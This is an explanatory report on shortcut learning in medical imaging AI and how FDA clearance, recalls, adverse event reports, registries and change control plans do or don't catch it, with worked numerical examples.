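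Expert checklists can suggest which cues a model might use as shortcuts. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025), 92 experts agreed on 18 common pitfalls in testing AI for surgical video and 124 recommended practices. One pitfall is false correlations in the data. For example, a model might recognise a hospital by its type of camera, or infer that an instrument is present from the colour of the surgeon's gloves. The experts want developers to identify, before the test, sources of variation such as equipment, patients and surgical technique, and to analyse them separately.

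In their experiments, seven programs that outline instruments in surgical video seemed to perform steadily overall, but the median score fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 on frames where instruments crossed. The drop shows a weakness on hard images, not necessarily a shortcut, but breaking down results in the same way would help to expose one. The experts also warn against treating frames from one operation as independent. Doing so made the confidence intervals for one outlining task less than half as wide as they should have been. A company that treats several X-rays of each patient as independent would make a similar mistake.

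Reinke and colleagues say their list is meant to help developers choose suitable practices and isn't an exhaustive checklist or a compliance framework. A regulator therefore couldn't simply adopt it as a set of requirements.

Screening the data is a more systematic way to choose which attributes to test. *Data Audit*, a 2023 paper cited by Reinke and colleagues and co-written by Nicholas Petrick of the FDA, rates each recorded attribute by how much it reveals about the diagnosis and how easily a model can detect it in the image. An attribute that scores high on both, like the scanner in the hip fracture study, is a good candidate for a matched or edited test. This method can't screen for cues that nobody recorded.

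Developers can also run many detectors at once. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents free software with over 20 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal features and a list of patient attributes. On artificial data without any shortcut, three of the methods raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but the software then missed weak shortcuts, which only five methods flagged. On real chest X-rays, the methods gave identical results for age and race in every model, although the two attributes are very different, and the researchers treat this as a limitation. Many of the methods also detect information that a model encodes without testing whether the model uses it.

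False alarms are a fair objection to longer lists of required tests. If a company tested a device that used no shortcuts for 20 cues, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. The company might then spend months investigating a fault that doesn't exist. A regulator, however, worries that a company free to choose its own cues will choose ones its device is likely to pass. Agreeing on a short list before the test would address both concerns. For a pneumothorax device, the list would start with chest drains. The company would then use a direct edit only for cues that raise an alarm.

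## Do recalls and monitoring show what clearance missed?

Companies have recalled dozens of AI-enabled devices, many within a year of authorisation, so premarket review misses some faults. The published records don't show whether any of those faults was a shortcut. Recall records give a broad cause such as "software design", and an adverse event report usually describes what happened to one patient. Monitoring that compares a device's performance across hospitals and scanners could reveal more, but in the United States it has only just begun.

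### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In a recall, a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces is removed or corrected. The manufacturer usually starts the recall voluntarily, and for software the correction may be just an update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 devices in November 2024 and found 182 recall events for 60 of them (6.3%). They counted each FDA recall number separately for each device, so one problem can produce several events.

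Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events (60%) to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. Most of the rest were physical or biochemical hazards. Software that only reads scans is very unlikely to cause these, but the FDA's list also includes scanners and laboratory machines with built-in AI.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The growth of the list could explain part of this, because a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not of devices, and the team estimates that 96.6% of devices get through their first year without a recall.

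### Did missing validation cause the recalls?

Devices with no clinical validation in their public summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 events, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that 510(k) review may miss early failures. They propose requiring prospective tests, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

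Those remedies may be sensible, but the association doesn't show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Hardware is a likely confounder, because a scanner has more parts that can fail than a program does, and its manufacturer may have less reason to run a clinical study of the AI inside it. The invented figures below assume that a clinical study doesn't affect the risk of recall.

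| Product | Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with hardware | No | 150 | 18 (12%) |
| Software with hardware | Yes | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| Software alone | No | 150 | 3 (2%) |
| Software alone | Yes | 450 | 9 (2%) |

Of the 300 devices without a study, 21 (7%) had a recall, compared with 15 (3%) of the 500 devices with a study. The gap arises only because most of the hardware products had no study.

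Lee's team adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accounted for hardware in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed the 903 devices from the audit by Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of these devices by August 2024. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment for other characteristics, the combined products were recalled at 4.45 times the rate of the others (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66).

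Clinical evidence mattered much less in this analysis. Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. For a typical radiology product with hardware, though, the model estimated a one-year risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Devices with no public information on whether a study was done had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still treat missing information as an important risk factor, which is a stronger conclusion than that interval supports. However, their method shrinks weak associations towards zero, so it may understate a real effect.

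The link between company type and recalls is also hard to interpret. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But a large company may have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to handle a recall. Neither study could take account of how many patients each device had scanned.

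Finally, "no reported validation" describes the public summary, and Diab and Lotter argue that companies often test more than their summaries show.

### What the recorded causes mean

Even a complete list of recalls would be a poor guide to shortcut learning. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) sorted 162 recalls of cleared AI devices by the root cause in the FDA's records. The most common cause was software design, with 68 recalls (42%). Another 37 (23%) were still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general.

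None of the root causes is a shortcut, a site effect or unrepresentative training data. If a company found that its pneumothorax software relied on chest drains, it would probably record the cause as software design, as it would for a programming error that attached results to the wrong patient. "Diagnostic or measurement error" in Lee's study is just as broad. To tell these faults apart, a researcher would have to read the company's description of each recall, which might not explain the cause in enough detail.

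The root cause also comes mainly from the manufacturer's own investigation, which the FDA then checks. A company that never tested for a shortcut is unlikely to name one as the cause. Lee's team excluded software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, so a company could have corrected a shortcut in a routine update without adding to the count.

### When the software misses a finding

The FDA also collects adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that would likely cause one if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too.

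Most findings missed by imaging software never reach this reporting system. In the Geneva study, Aidoc's haemorrhage software missed 53 of 331 haemorrhages. The residents, who couldn't see its output, caught 47 of those 53. In a hospital using the software in the same way, those 47 patients would get the right diagnosis and nobody would have an injury to report. The residents also missed the other six. A hospital that reviewed those six cases would probably record them as the residents' mistakes, because triage software leaves the doctor to read the scan.

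In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 to cleared AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Only two reports carried the FDA's product code for radiology triage software. The software made more errors than those reports show, since Aidoc's neck fracture product missed 55 fractures in the Wisconsin study alone.

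A report about an imaging error can also be misleading, because the software may not have caused the error. In a 2019 case, HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart scan was negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain and another scan showed the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst.

Babic and colleagues point out that some faults appear only across many patients. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong about the group, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. Similarly, one false alarm in a patient with a chest drain doesn't show that a device is using the drain as a shortcut. A researcher would need to compare results from many patients with and without drains.

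The reports contain too little information for such comparisons. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates or compare devices. The reports are also not a reliable early warning, because Ren's team found no matching American report or European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

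FDA announced in March that a newer system, which was due to take over device reports by the end of May 2026, publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication won't help with errors that nobody reports. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers provide quarterly performance updates, including checks on whether medically similar patients get similar results. These checks could expose a shortcut if the patients differed in the suspected cue.

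ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, now accepts reports of AI errors through its voluntary reporting network. It asks for any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. Staff don't have to show that the device malfunctioned, but they still have to suspect that the software played a part.

### Comparing hospitals after sale

A registry can find errors that no one has noticed, because it collects routine results as well as incidents. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, launched one called Assess-AI in November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry compares a hospital's software with national benchmarks and with similar hospitals. It also records the scanner, imaging protocol and software version, and checks the AI's results against the radiologists' reports.

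These records could provide the second grade of evidence for a shortcut, errors that correlate with a particular site or scanner. They could also help detect problems like the one in Aberdeen, where Mia's recall rate jumped each time a mammography machine received a software update. A registry that recorded the dates of such updates could show the same jump at other hospitals.

But hospitals that share a cue such as chest drains would all match the national benchmark, so the registry would have to separate patients with and without drains. Radiologists often mention drains in their reports, so the registry may be able to do this without anyone relabelling the images.

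Overall agreement with the radiologists' reports is also a weak measure when disease is rare, so a useful comparison has to report sensitivity separately. Suppose the reports are accurate, 50 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and the software has a specificity of 90%. If its sensitivity fell from 92% to 80%, it would miss six more patients, but its agreement with the reports would fall only from 90.1% to 89.5%.

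The registry started small, with four health systems fully live and dozens more at various stages of joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. On 1 December 2026 the ACR also launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor the software, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

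### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many devices are evaluated mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked which measures and data sources hospitals and companies use, what should trigger a closer look, and what hinders monitoring. The agency said the request proposed no policy change.

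Most of the questions concern drift, a change in performance over time as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Monitoring for drift can expose a shortcut when the link between cue and disease breaks, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. It is much less useful for a shortcut that has caused errors since installation. Software that misses 40% of untreated pneumothorax cases in both its first and twelfth months hasn't drifted. Finding that fault requires comparing groups of patients, or running a local test before the software is switched on, like the one at Trillium Health Partners.

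The American Hospital Association replied that manufacturers should have monitoring duties that depend on the device's risk, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance. It also wanted adverse event reports to cover AI-specific risks, according to MedTech Dive.

No binding monitoring requirement appears to have followed by early December 2026. In August the FDA again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It has also hired ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract in November and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part.

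Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish its results on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first full year of results is unlikely before 2028. How useful those results are for detecting shortcuts will depend on whether the hospitals record treatments and equipment as well as accuracy.

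### Updating a device without a new submission

A manufacturer that discovers a shortcut may want to retrain its model, which could require a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan can avoid this. The company describes its future changes in the original submission, and the FDA reviews them in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover three things:

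- the changes the company intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- their likely effects, including any risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without asking again. Other changes may need a new submission.

The guidance summary doesn't mention retesting at new hospitals, and the guidance isn't binding. A company has to retest at new sites if its own authorised plan requires it. The new regulation for measurement software with a change control plan, 892.2055, requires an independent test set, but the patients in that set can still come from hospitals that supplied the training data.

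Retesting matters because an update can strengthen a shortcut while improving the overall result. Suppose a plan allows any update that doesn't lower sensitivity on a fixed test set of 500 pneumothorax cases, 400 of them with a drain. An update could pass by detecting more of the cases with a drain, even if it missed more of the 100 without one.

| Version | Flagged with a drain (of 400) | Flagged without a drain (of 100) | Overall sensitivity |
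|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 380 | 60 | 88% |
| Updated | 400 | 50 | 90% |

The update passes even though it misses ten more of the untreated patients. Retesting at new hospitals might not reveal this either, so the plan would also need a separate accuracy limit for patients without a drain. Updates also need retesting at the old hospitals, because when Wu and colleagues retrained their research models on data from a new hospital, accuracy rose there but fell at the original one.

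Few radiology devices have such plans so far. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found plans for 34 of 870 radiology devices, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The most common planned changes included retraining on new data and making the software work with more equipment, either of which could introduce or remove a shortcut. The public summaries scored from 0 to 8 on an eight-point scale of completeness and averaged 5. None described continuous monitoring or specified what fall in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer will test an update on patients like the hospital's.
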